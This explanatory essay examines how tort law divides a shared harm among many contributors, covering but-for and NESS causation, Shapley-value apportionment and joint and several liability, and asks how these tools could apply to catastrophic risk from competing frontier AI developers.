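# How law divides a shared risk among many contributors, and whether it could do so for AI developers

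## What does it mean for many actors to share one risk?

Many serious harms come from several people or companies, each of whom adds only part of the danger. City smog comes from thousands of exhaust pipes, and a poisoned river may carry waste from a dozen factories. Courts and regulators have developed ways to divide such a harm, or the risk of it, among the contributors. Some determine who pays the victims, while others limit in advance how much danger each contributor may create. The same problem now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several of them are building systems that could cause a catastrophe.

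### How the risks add up

Suppose that ten firms each run a 1% chance, over a year, of causing the same disaster. How likely is the disaster?

If the firms' failures are independent, so that one firm's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the easiest route is to work out the chance that nothing happens. Each firm gets through the year safely with probability 0.99. All ten do so with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.904. The aggregate risk, meaning the probability that the harm occurs through the conduct of all the actors together, is what remains:

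aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The answer falls a little short of 10% because simple addition double-counts the years in which two firms fail. This overlap hardly matters when the risks are small, but it dominates when they are large. In a comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, a reader imagined AI developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, with a 90% chance that the first such system does so. Two developers give an 86.4% chance of doom, and a third, exactly as reckless as the others, raises it by less than three percentage points, to 89.28%.

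Risk accumulates over time just as it does across actors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses a version of the formula that shows this clearly. A hazard is a rate of danger per month, and hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across months and firms. If their sum is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). One firm with a hazard of 1% a month accumulates 0.12 in a year, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. Ten such firms accumulate 1.2, which gives a chance of about 70%.

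### When the firms are not independent

The assumption that the firms' risks are independent is often wrong. Suppose all ten firms bought the same safety valve, and there is a 1% chance that the valve has a hidden flaw that will cause the disaster. Each firm still runs a 1% risk, but either all of them fail or none does, so the aggregate risk is also 1%. If about half of each firm's risk comes from the valve and half from its own carelessness, the total is about 5.4%. As long as each firm's own risk stays at 1%, the total must be between 1% and 10%, however the risks depend on one another.

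Correlation bunches failures together without changing their expected number, which is one tenth of a failure a year in every version. Bunching helps if the first failure does all the damage, but it can be much worse if ten failures do ten times the damage, or if the firms were relying on each other's safeguards to catch mistakes. Insurers worry a good deal about failures that happen together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, lists several dangers that could hit many developers or users at once, including attacks that poison training data across the industry and "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat the safeguards of many models.

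The evidence on how closely AI developers' failures would correlate is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely reason, though some of the answers may also have leaked into that data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Forecasting errors are very different from catastrophes, and nobody can measure the correlation of catastrophes that have not happened. Still, these results are evidence against treating developers' risks as independent.

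Competition pushes the other way, because it changes each firm's 1% risk. If rivalry leads each of the ten firms to cut corners until its risk is 2%, the total rises from 9.6% to 18.3%, assuming the risks are independent. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which extra teams can raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

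Gan's model gives illustrative numbers for the effect over the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Two racing labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%. A common rule on how much computing power three labs may put into research lowers the figure to 6%. In these cases Gan assumes that adding a lab does not by itself add hazard, so the whole rise comes from labs choosing to go faster. Each lab weighs only its own part of the danger its speed creates, but keeps the full advantage of arriving early. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since the 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, but the direction of the effect is better supported. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a different model, by Ethan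 Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety as more firms enter.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. In its two-player game, unsafe moves brought faster progress and a higher chance of a setback. As the title indicates, the paper links unsafe choices to falling behind. But the setback fell on the player who took the risk, so the players had less reason to be careless than firms whose disasters would harm everyone.

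### The legal vocabulary

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have been wronged sue whoever is responsible. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money meant to compensate for the loss. Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, which means the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, many courts instead apply strict liability, which makes defendants pay for the harm however careful they were. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or, more often, to stop doing something. Under regulation, by contrast, a public authority sets rules in advance and enforces them whether or not anyone has been harmed.

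Under both negligence and strict liability, the victim has to prove causation. Under the standard test, called the but-for test, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test appears in the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The defendant need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The victim must normally show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%.

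The test gives a rather odd result for the ten firms in the opening example. Suppose their risks are independent, the disaster happens, and the evidence points clearly to firm seven. Firm seven is the but-for cause, so it pays. The other nine owe nothing, even though they ran exactly the same risk.

### Five ways of sharing a harm

In other cases several actors share the harm as well, and it matters a great deal how they share it.

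In the simplest case, each actor causes a separate part of the harm. Suppose two farmers let their cattle stray onto a neighbour's land, and one herd ruins the wheat while the other ruins the barley. Each farmer can pay for the crop their own herd ruined.

More often the acts combine. Two factories each release a dose of a chemical that the fish in a river could survive, and the two doses together kill them. Both factories are but-for causes, since the fish would have lived if either one had not released its dose. Lawyers call this harm indivisible because it does not split into parts that each factory caused separately. AI models could combine in a similar way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone might use two models with slightly different abilities to do more harm than either model would allow alone.

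In a third situation, there is no evidence to show which actor caused the harm. Two hunters fire carelessly in the same direction, one pellet hits a passer-by, and no one can tell whose gun it came from. The ordinary rule requires a probability of more than 50%, and the probability that each hunter caused the injury is exactly 50%, so the victim would lose against both. With ten possible culprits, the probability is 10% each. The American Law Institute's solution is to shift the burden of proof to the defendants, but only if the victim sues everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm.

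Sometimes each act would have been enough to cause the harm alone. Suppose two people carelessly start fires, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. The but-for test fails here because removing either fire alone would not have saved the house. Under the test, neither fire is a cause, so nobody is liable for the loss. The Restatement has a separate section for such cases. Sebok (2024) reads that section to mean that two wrongful causes make a completed tort if they acted at the same time and each was sufficient. The shared valve from earlier can produce the same pattern if ten plants fail on the same day and any one of them would have done all the damage.

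Finally, one actor's conduct can make the others more dangerous. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers*, a 1968 Delaware case, two drivers were racing on a public road. One lost control, slid about 300 feet at some 70 miles an hour and hit the Rogers car. The other, Bierczynski, stayed in the proper lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision. The Delaware Supreme Court held that there was enough evidence for the jury to consider both drivers a cause. A later Delaware decision, *Wyatt v. Clendaniel*, quotes the general rule from that case that everyone who takes part in a race on a public highway is liable to any outsider whom the race injures. The resemblance to an AI race is obvious but limited. Two drivers on one stretch of road know that they are racing each other, while a developer accused of speeding up a rival would answer that it was merely competing, which is lawful and usually welcome.

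A real case can fall into several of these categories. An AI catastrophe might fit any of the last four, depending on how it happened.

### What a rule is for

A legal rule about shared harm may compensate the victims, deter dangerous conduct by making it expensive enough that people take more care, or prevent the harm directly by forbidding the conduct or stopping it in time. One rule can serve more than one of these purposes. Article 10:101 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by legal scholars, states that damages serve to compensate and also aim to prevent harm. Visscher discusses this provision in *The Principles of European Tort Law*. But a rule can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. For example, a fund that promptly pays every victim from general taxes provides compensation but doesn't deter anyone from causing harm.

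Courts award damages after a harm, whereas regulation applies before it, as can an injunction if someone goes to court in time. The threat of damages can also make a firm take care beforehand, but only if the firm expects to be sued and to have the money to pay. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion and owns assets of $100 billion. The expected loss to others is $10 billion, but the firm can expect to pay at most $1 billion, so it will take only as much care as that smaller sum justifies. If the disaster would leave no working courts, the threat of damages gives the firm no reason to take care.

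The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about the risk than the authority does, while regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. The choice also depends on what each system costs to run. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both together is generally better than using either alone.

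Gan's model isn't about liability, but it gives a rough idea of how much deterrence alone might reduce the risk. An ideal liability rule might make each of the three labs count in full the hazard that its own research adds. If the labs did so while still competing for the commercial prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

### Tolerable parts, intolerable total

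A recurring difficulty with shared risk is that each contribution may look tolerable when the total is not. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If ten firms each independently run a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, each firm's risk over five years is just under 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 40%, about four times the 10% level.

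Older industries largely avoid the problem by allowing each source very little risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ten plants at one in a million add up to a risk of one in 100,000, which a regulator could still accept. If each plant's risk were 1%, the total would be about 10%, and that total would become the main concern.

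Frontier developers often instead measure marginal risk, the risk that one actor adds given what all the others are already doing. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to their competitors' models as a baseline. This approach has some merit, because marginal risk is easier to estimate than the total, and if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may protect hardly anyone. But that last argument holds only if the danger doesn't grow with the number of users and the company judges the rival's safeguards correctly from outside. Even then, small increases can accumulate unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can seem safe beside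 the existing ones while the combined danger becomes unacceptable.

Marginal risk is badly misleading in the shared valve case, because any nine of the firms would produce the same 1% risk without the tenth. Every firm can truthfully say that it adds nothing, yet the danger remains. *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that a virus laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because a second, equally careless laboratory has opened. Even when the firms are independent, their marginal risks don't add up to the total. Each firm adds about 0.91 percentage points to the risk from the other nine, so the ten contributions sum to 9.1 percentage points, while the total risk is 9.6%. Working out each firm's share therefore requires a separate method.

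## How large is each actor's share?

Before a court or regulator can divide a risk among several actors, it has to decide which of them contributed to it. When every contribution is small, everyone may escape liability under the but-for test.

### When a small contribution counts as a cause

The but-for test fails for the two merging fires because either fire would have been enough alone. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a harder case from the American Law Institute's commentary on its Restatement. Three people independently and carelessly lean on a car at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over the kerb and down the mountain. Unlike either fire, one person's push would not have been enough alone, but any two would have. The car would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, so none of them is a but-for cause.

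In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix that built on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. His NESS test defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply it, one looks for a group of the acts and conditions actually present that would have been enough to produce the harm, then removes the act in question. If the rest of the group is no longer enough, the act is a cause. The first two people's pushes form such a group, because together they move the car and neither does alone. The same reasoning makes the third person a cause. Each fire is also a cause, because it was enough to do the damage without the other. Someone speeding on a distant highway at the same moment is not a cause, because no group of acts needs their speeding to move the car.

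Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001) reported that most scholars preferred Wright's version to Hart and Honoré's. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) described growing acceptance of his version among courts that learn of it. Wright is not neutral about his own work, and the courts' record looks more mixed. Section 26 of the Restatement keeps the but-for test as the general rule, and section 27 supplements it where a harm has several sufficient causes. According to Garmisa (2021), the highest court of Massachusetts held that the but-for test is right for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) described the theory behind section 27 as seldom used and reported that the American Law Institute was under pressure to drop it.

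Section 27 is important when many small doses add up. Ferey and Dehez quote an asbestos example by the legal scholar Michael Green. Suppose it takes 100 units of exposure to cause a cancer, and 21 companies supply five units each. Every company can argue that the victim would still have inhaled 100 units without its product. Under the Institute's commentary, all 21 are still causes. In a harder version, one company supplies 100 units and another supplies five. The five units are part of a sufficient set only if one may combine them with just 95 of the other company's 100, and the Institute takes no position on whether this is allowed.

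### Harmless alone, harmful together

Judges faced the same problem with polluted streams long before Wright. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (Kellogg, 1904), 26 mill owners drained sewage into a New York creek. Each mill did only nominal damage, but the combined stench spoiled the property of a man downstream, who sued for $1,000 and an injunction. Judge Kellogg held that the man could not claim damages from the owners jointly, because each owed only for the damage he had done himself. But the man could seek a single injunction against all of them. One mill's drainage might be a reasonable use of the creek on its own but unreasonable when 25 other mills were draining into it too. Kellogg also thought it fair to assume that each owner knew what the others were doing.

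In a case about hydraulic mining on the Yuba River in California, Judge Sawyer likewise let a landowner sue several independent companies together for an injunction, because their debris had mixed long before it reached the land. It makes sense to treat injunctions and damages differently, since a court can order 26 mills to stop without knowing how much each one contributed, but needs some measure of their contributions to set separate damages.

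The US Supreme Court had to find such a measure in a criminal case. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed the same victim. She asked for nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment. Thousands of other people possessed her images, and nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without Paroline. Justice Kennedy (2014), in *Paroline v. United States*, called tests like the one for the car "a kind of legal fiction", but accepted the reason for having them. Without them, victims would have no remedy when many wrongdoers hurt them instead of one.

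Kennedy nonetheless refused to make Paroline pay for everything. He said trial courts should set an amount that fits the offender's relative role in causing the losses, considering factors such as the likely number of offenders and whether this one had distributed the images. He gave no formula, but he wanted the award to be neither severe nor token. Equal division would probably produce a token award, since 10,000 possessors would owe $340 each. *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse* (2019) attributes the courts' trouble with such cases to their attachment to causal tests that fail for duplicated causes. That criticism is fair, but the NESS test would only have established that Paroline was a cause, and the trial judge would still have had to choose an amount.

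### Parfit's torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore contributions because they are too small to notice. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, a case that the New Statesman retells. In the ordinary version, each torturer turns up one victim's pain by a thousand steps. In the other version, each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's pain by one step. No victim can feel a single step, yet all thousand end up in the same agony as in the ordinary version. If imperceptible effects didn't count, none of these torturers would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms no one. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same issue about the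 explosion at Chernobyl and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which may have harmed many people slightly and imperceptibly.

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew his own appeal to joint effects, writing that "the mistake was mine". The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. The torturers are less of a problem for that view than they first appear, because a thousand of them produce a thousand agonies. On average, each one adds as much suffering as if he had tortured a single person, but spread very thinly across all the victims.

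Duplicated causes are harder to handle this way. If 1,001 torturers pressed their buttons together and the machines stopped at 1,000 steps, no single press would make a difference. An act consequentialist would need another reason to call each press wrong, such as the risk that it might have mattered. The NESS test counts all 1,001 presses as causes. On this point the law is closer to Parfit's first view than to his second.

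### Four measures of a share

There are at least four ways to measure an actor's contribution. An equal share is the total risk divided by the number of actors. A stand-alone share is the risk that an actor would create if nobody else acted. A marginal share is the actor's marginal risk, which is the amount it adds to the risk that everyone else creates. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the amount an actor adds when the actors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

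The reader's example with the 80% and 90% chances comes from the argument over *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post by David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable. In that example, one developer alone creates a risk of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With two developers, the chance that at least one builds a deadly system is 96%, and the risk is 86.4%. With three, those figures are 99.2% and 89.28%.

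The first developer to arrive adds 72 percentage points, the second adds 14.4 and the third adds 2.88. Since the developers are identical, each can truthfully call itself the third, so each has a marginal share of 2.88 points. The three marginal shares sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk that the developers create together. The stand-alone shares have the opposite fault and sum to 216%, which is impossible for a probability. In the Shapley calculation each developer comes first, second and third equally often:

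(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points

The three shares of 29.76 add up to the full 89.28, with no gaps or double counting. For identical developers, the Shapley value is the same as an equal share, but the two differ when developers pose different risks. Suppose two firms run independent risks of 4% and 1%. Their total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or 4.96%. The riskier firm adds 4 percentage points if it is counted first and 3.96 if it is counted second, an average of 3.98. The safer firm adds 1 point or 0.96, an average of 0.98.

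| Measure | Each of three identical developers | Sum | Firm with 4% risk | Firm with 1% risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29.76 | 89.28 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 4.96 |
| Stand-alone | 72 | 216 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2.88 | 8.64 | 3.96 | 0.96 | 4.92 |
| Shapley | 29.76 | 89.28 | 3.98 | 0.98 | 4.96 |

All figures are percentage points. For the pair, every measure except the equal share gives nearly the same answer, so a court could use whichever of those is easiest to estimate with little effect on the result. The choice becomes important when the risks overlap, either because they are large or for some other reason. For the ten firms with the shared valve, each firm's marginal share is zero, its stand-alone share is 1, and its Shapley value is 0.1.

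The general formula gives the same results without listing the orders:

share of actor i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of actors, S is any group that includes actor i, s is the size of that group, and v(S) is the harm or risk that the group would produce without the others. The sum runs over all such groups. With three actors, the weight is 1/3 for the actor alone, 1/6 for each of the two pairs, and 1/3 for all three together.

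Ferey and Dehez apply the formula to a pond in which salmon die once the water holds more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. The first firm is a but-for cause, because without it there would have been only 60 units. Neither of the others is, because removing just one of them would still leave 80. Under the but-for test, the first firm would therefore pay for all the fish. The formula instead considers the six possible orders in which the firms could add the chemical. The first firm pushes the total past 75 units in four of those orders and each of the others does so in one, so the Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If liability were divided by quantity, the first firm would pay only 45%. Courts sometimes use a similar method, dividing liability by sales when nobody knows whose product did the harm.

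### The dispute over marginal risk

Krueger objected to using marginal risk as an official standard, as several AI companies do in their safety frameworks. Besides the moral objection that other people's recklessness is no excuse, he argued that the standard works against cooperation. In his view, developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and a rule that takes everyone else's risks as given makes building them seem normal.

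Krueger also had practical objections. A developer can keep its marginal risk low by splitting the same progress into smaller, more frequent releases. If the limit were two points per release, a company could add ten points in ten releases without breaking it. A limit on the rate of increase might stop this, but he had not seen anyone propose one. Even then, several developers could each use up the permitted rate, so ten companies each adding one point a month would together add about ten points a month.

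Krueger also argued that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, and that cutting a chance of human extinction by that much would hardly make it acceptable. The reader devised the 80% example to answer this argument, and the answer is correct, since the marginal risk in that example is 2.88 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. Krueger conceded that his estimate had been too naive, but said, correctly, that it works better for small risks. Three independent risks of 1% make a total of 2.97%, of which the last adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. His original figure is also right if it is read as each developer's share of the total. A third of 89.28% is 29.76%, which is the Shapley value.

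The same comment called the scenario terrible and agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination, so the reader wasn't defending marginal risk either. Krueger added that if a single project really were that dangerous, its builders would have selfish reasons to stop. The developers would then mainly need assurance that the others would stop too. With smaller risks, though, each might be tempted to continue even if all the others stopped.

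Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI in the way Krueger described, and that people who build it think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticising the institutional use of the concept, not anyone's personal reasons. But the objection matters for the choice of measure. Suppose that the third developer in the example is more careful, so that its system would kill everyone with a probability of 50% instead of 90%, and that all the developers who succeed are equally likely to be first. Alone, the careful developer would create a 40% risk. When it joins the other two, the total risk falls from 86.4% to about 76.1%, because it sometimes succeeds before a more reckless rival. Its marginal risk is therefore about minus 10.3 points. Its Shapley share is plus 8.3 points, because the average includes the orders in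 which it joins first and has no rivals to displace.

A case in Parfit's book favours the marginal measure. Four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to fill any empty place. One of the four could leave and save ten other people alone. If she credits herself with a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives, she will stay and the ten will die. If she considers only the difference she makes, she will leave, the fifth person will take her place, and everyone will live. The marginal measure is the right one for someone deciding what to do, as long as the others behave as she expects. Krueger's objection is strongest when they don't. For example, an AI developer's entry may make its rivals hurry, and its offer to stop may persuade them to stop too.

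### Shapley shares in court

Unlike someone deciding whether to act, someone dividing a loss after the event needs shares that add up to the whole, which rules out the marginal and stand-alone measures in most cases. Ferey and Dehez argue for the Shapley value because it has four properties: the payments add up to the victim's loss, an actor who never makes any difference pays nothing, two actors who always make the same difference pay the same, and each actor pays the same total whether two separate harms are settled together or apart. It is the only rule with all four. The first three are easy to recognise in tort law, and Ferey and Dehez connect the last to the Restatement's advice to apportion separable parts of a harm separately.

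Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, find the same logic in an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt. The hospital that treated her then negligently advised an amputation. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought part of the money back from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal put the loss from the fall alone at £53,945 and left it with the bank. It assigned 25% of the remaining £112,008, the cost of the amputation, to the bank and 75% to the trust. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. The ordinary Shapley value would have divided the cost of the amputation equally, because the amputation would not have happened without both the fall and the bad advice. The judges gave the trust a larger share because they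 thought it was more to blame, and Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted version of the Shapley value gives exactly the court's result.

They also propose a test of fairness for any division of a loss. Nobody should pay less than the harm they would have caused alone, or more than the harm they added to everyone else's. The division in *Webb* passes. No division can pass for the two fires, because each fire alone would have done all the damage and neither added anything to the other. Ferey and Dehez point out that the Shapley value still gives a sensible answer, half each. Independent risks of the same catastrophe also fail the test, though by a smaller margin. The firm with the 4% risk would have to bear at least 4 percentage points and at most 3.96. So this argument for Shapley shares doesn't apply to overlapping risks, although the four properties still do.

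Ferey and Dehez focus mainly on fairness after a harm has happened, and they warn that a fair division may not give people the best incentives beforehand. In some models, the best incentives would require the injurers to pay more in total than the victim lost. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, however, finds that liability based on either the NESS test or the Shapley value produces optimal incentives.

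A bigger obstacle is that the calculation needs a figure for every subgroup of actors, which means seven figures for three developers and 1,023 for ten. In *Webb*, the only hypothetical figure that posed any difficulty was the cost of the fall without the amputation. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that asbestos cases are much harder and suggest using epidemiological models to estimate the expected harm from each combination of exposures. Those models rely on records of many people who fell ill, and there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes.

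If the developers' risks were independent, one could calculate the combined risk of every subgroup from the individual risks. They are not independent, because developers share technology and compete with each other. In Gan's racing model, the third lab's marginal contribution is 22 points, all of which comes from the labs' decisions to go faster. To calculate Shapley shares for real developers, one would have to estimate how each possible group of them would have behaved without the rest.

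## When can one contributor be made to pay for everything?

Shapley shares are hard to calculate, but a court can often compensate the victim without them. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, and the wrongdoers have to divide the loss among themselves. Under several liability, each party owes the victim only its own share. The choice between the two rules matters most when a wrongdoer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes.

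### Acting together, or causing one harm

The Supreme Court of California's *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978) explains where the rule comes from. Glen Gregos, a teenager, permanently lost the use of his legs in a cross-country race for novice motorcyclists. He sued the two organisations that sponsored the race. One of them, the American Motorcycle Association, blamed his parents for letting him enter and argued that it should owe Glen no more than its own percentage of the fault. The court allowed the association to bring a claim against the parents but refused to reduce what it might owe Glen.

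According to Justice Tobriner's opinion, joint and several liability began with people who acted in concert. Every member of a conspiracy was responsible for what any other member did to carry out the plan, so a lookout who never touched the victim could owe full damages for a beating. The two racing drivers in *Bierczynski* are a looser example, since neither planned to hurt anyone.

Courts later applied the same label, for a different reason, to people who acted independently and caused an indivisible harm, like the two factories whose chemicals together killed the fish. Each factory owes the full amount because its own negligence was a cause of the full harm, though neither is responsible for what the other did.

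The Association mainly argued that courts could now divide any injury, because juries in California had recently begun to assign percentages of fault. Tobriner replied that these percentages compare how blameworthy the parties are and do not divide the injury itself. A factory that a jury finds 70% to blame has not necessarily killed 70% of the fish.

The rule covers a good deal of American law. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) gives the example of botched surgery, where the surgeon, the hospital and the nurses may each owe the patient the full damages. It also cites price-fixing, where each member of a cartel is liable for three times the damage the whole cartel caused.

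### Dividing a $100 million loss

Suppose three firms negligently cause an indivisible loss of $100 million. A jury finds A 60% at fault, B 30% and C 10%, but A is insolvent and pays nothing. Under several liability, B pays $30 million and C pays $10 million. The victim collects $40 million and bears the other $60 million.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100 million from B, from C or from both, but no more than that in total. Suppose it collects everything from C. C then has a contribution claim, which lets a party that paid more than its share recover from the others who are liable. If B has to reimburse C only for B's 30%, C gets $30 million back and bears $70 million. If the victim had collected from B instead, B would have recovered $10 million from C and borne $90 million. Whichever firm the victim chose would bear the cost of A's insolvency.

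Reallocation solves this problem by spreading A's unpaid share over the solvent firms in proportion to their fault:

final payment = total loss × the firm's fault ÷ the combined fault of all solvent firms

B therefore bears 30/40 of the loss, or $75 million, and C bears 10/40, or $25 million. The victim still receives the full $100 million.

*Where Is the Principle of Fairness in Joint and Several Liability* (Brewer, 1985) describes a proposal in a uniform act to spread any uncollectible share over all the remaining parties, including a victim who was partly at fault. Suppose the loss is $100 million, A is 60% at fault but cannot pay, B is 20% at fault, and C and the victim are 10% each. The victim would normally collect $90 million from B and C. Under the proposal, B would bear $50 million, C $25 million and the victim $25 million. Missouri's highest court apparently rejected this approach.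 Zavos, writing about *American Motorcycle*, argued that California's own principles required it.

Contribution claims are newer than joint and several liability itself. Early courts refused them because they thought the law should not help a wrongdoer, so a defendant whom the victim singled out had to bear the whole loss. Alabama still generally refuses them, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026). Even where contribution is available, it need not follow fault. A note in the Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains that a "pro rata" share is an equal one, so three defendants would each be responsible for a third. *American Motorcycle* instead allowed California defendants to recover from each other in proportion to fault.

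A settlement with one firm reduces what the victim can claim from the others. Suppose C settles before the trial for $4 million. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes two ways to calculate the reduction. A court can subtract the $4 million, which leaves $96 million for the victim to claim from A and B. Or it can subtract C's 10% share, which leaves $90 million and makes the victim bear the $6 million discount it gave C. The first method lets a victim settle with one firm for a low sum and make the others pay the difference, so some courts hold a hearing to check that the settlement was made in good faith.

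### The defendant who is 1% at fault

Critics of the rule usually cite defendants who did very little wrong. The Empire Center, a think tank that wants New York to limit the rule, imagines a car accident that leads to an award of $1 million for pain and suffering. The defendant who is 99% at fault has $100,000 of insurance, and the one who is 1% at fault has millions. The second defendant pays the remaining $900,000, although 1% of the award is only $10,000. According to the Empire Center, this encourages lawyers to look for a wealthy defendant with a slight connection to the accident.

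Under several liability, the victim in that example would receive $110,000 and go without the other $890,000. *The Consequences of Being Even 1% Liable*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives the traditional justification for joint and several liability, that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair than burdening a minor wrongdoer who can afford it. Tobriner's distinction between blame and causation strengthens this argument. If the accident would not have happened without the second defendant's carelessness, that defendant caused all of the damage, however small its share of the blame. The argument is weaker when, as in *Paroline*, nobody can show that the defendant's conduct made any difference.

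Small contributors can also overpay even when everyone is solvent, because the victim may win against only one of them. In an example from Kornhauser and Revesz, two defendants, Row and Column, are 25% and 75% responsible for a $100 loss. The victim has a 50% chance of winning against each, and the two outcomes are independent. Row has a 25% chance of paying $25, if the victim beats both, and a 25% chance of paying $100, if the victim beats Row alone. Row's expected payment is therefore $31.25 and Column's is $43.75, so Row expects to pay about 70% as much as Column despite being a third as responsible.

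The victim expects to collect $75 in this example, instead of $50 under several liability. Whether that is fair depends on why each case has only a 50% chance of success. If both defendants are liable but the victim has trouble proving it, the higher figure brings their payments closer to the harm they did. If there is real doubt about whether they are liable, the higher figure overcharges them.

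Kornhauser and Revesz also point out that, contrary to common belief, solvent defendants do not always bear the whole cost of another defendant's insolvency. A victim who wins only against the insolvent defendant still goes unpaid, and a victim who settles may accept less because of that risk.

### The American retreat

By the 1980s many state legislatures agreed with the critics. Cohen and Grabiak (1987) reported for the Congressional Research Service that about half the states had recently modified or eliminated the rule. Arizona abolished it for most cases from the start of 1988. Myers, in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona*, thought the new law was just as unfair as the old one, because when a defendant was insolvent, the victim now bore the loss instead of the other defendants.

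The American Law Institute had to summarise this divided law in its Restatement on apportionment, which it adopted in May 1999, as Vandall, in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*, recounts. Instead of choosing one rule for indivisible harm, it set out five alternative "tracks". They give very different results for the $100 million loss:

| Track | Victim collects | B bears | C bears |
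|---|---|---|---|
| A. Joint and several liability | 100 | depends on contribution claims | depends on contribution claims |
| B. Several liability | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| C. Joint and several liability with reallocation | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| D. Joint and several liability only above a threshold of fault | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| E. Different rules for different types of damages | 70 | 52.5 | 17.5 |

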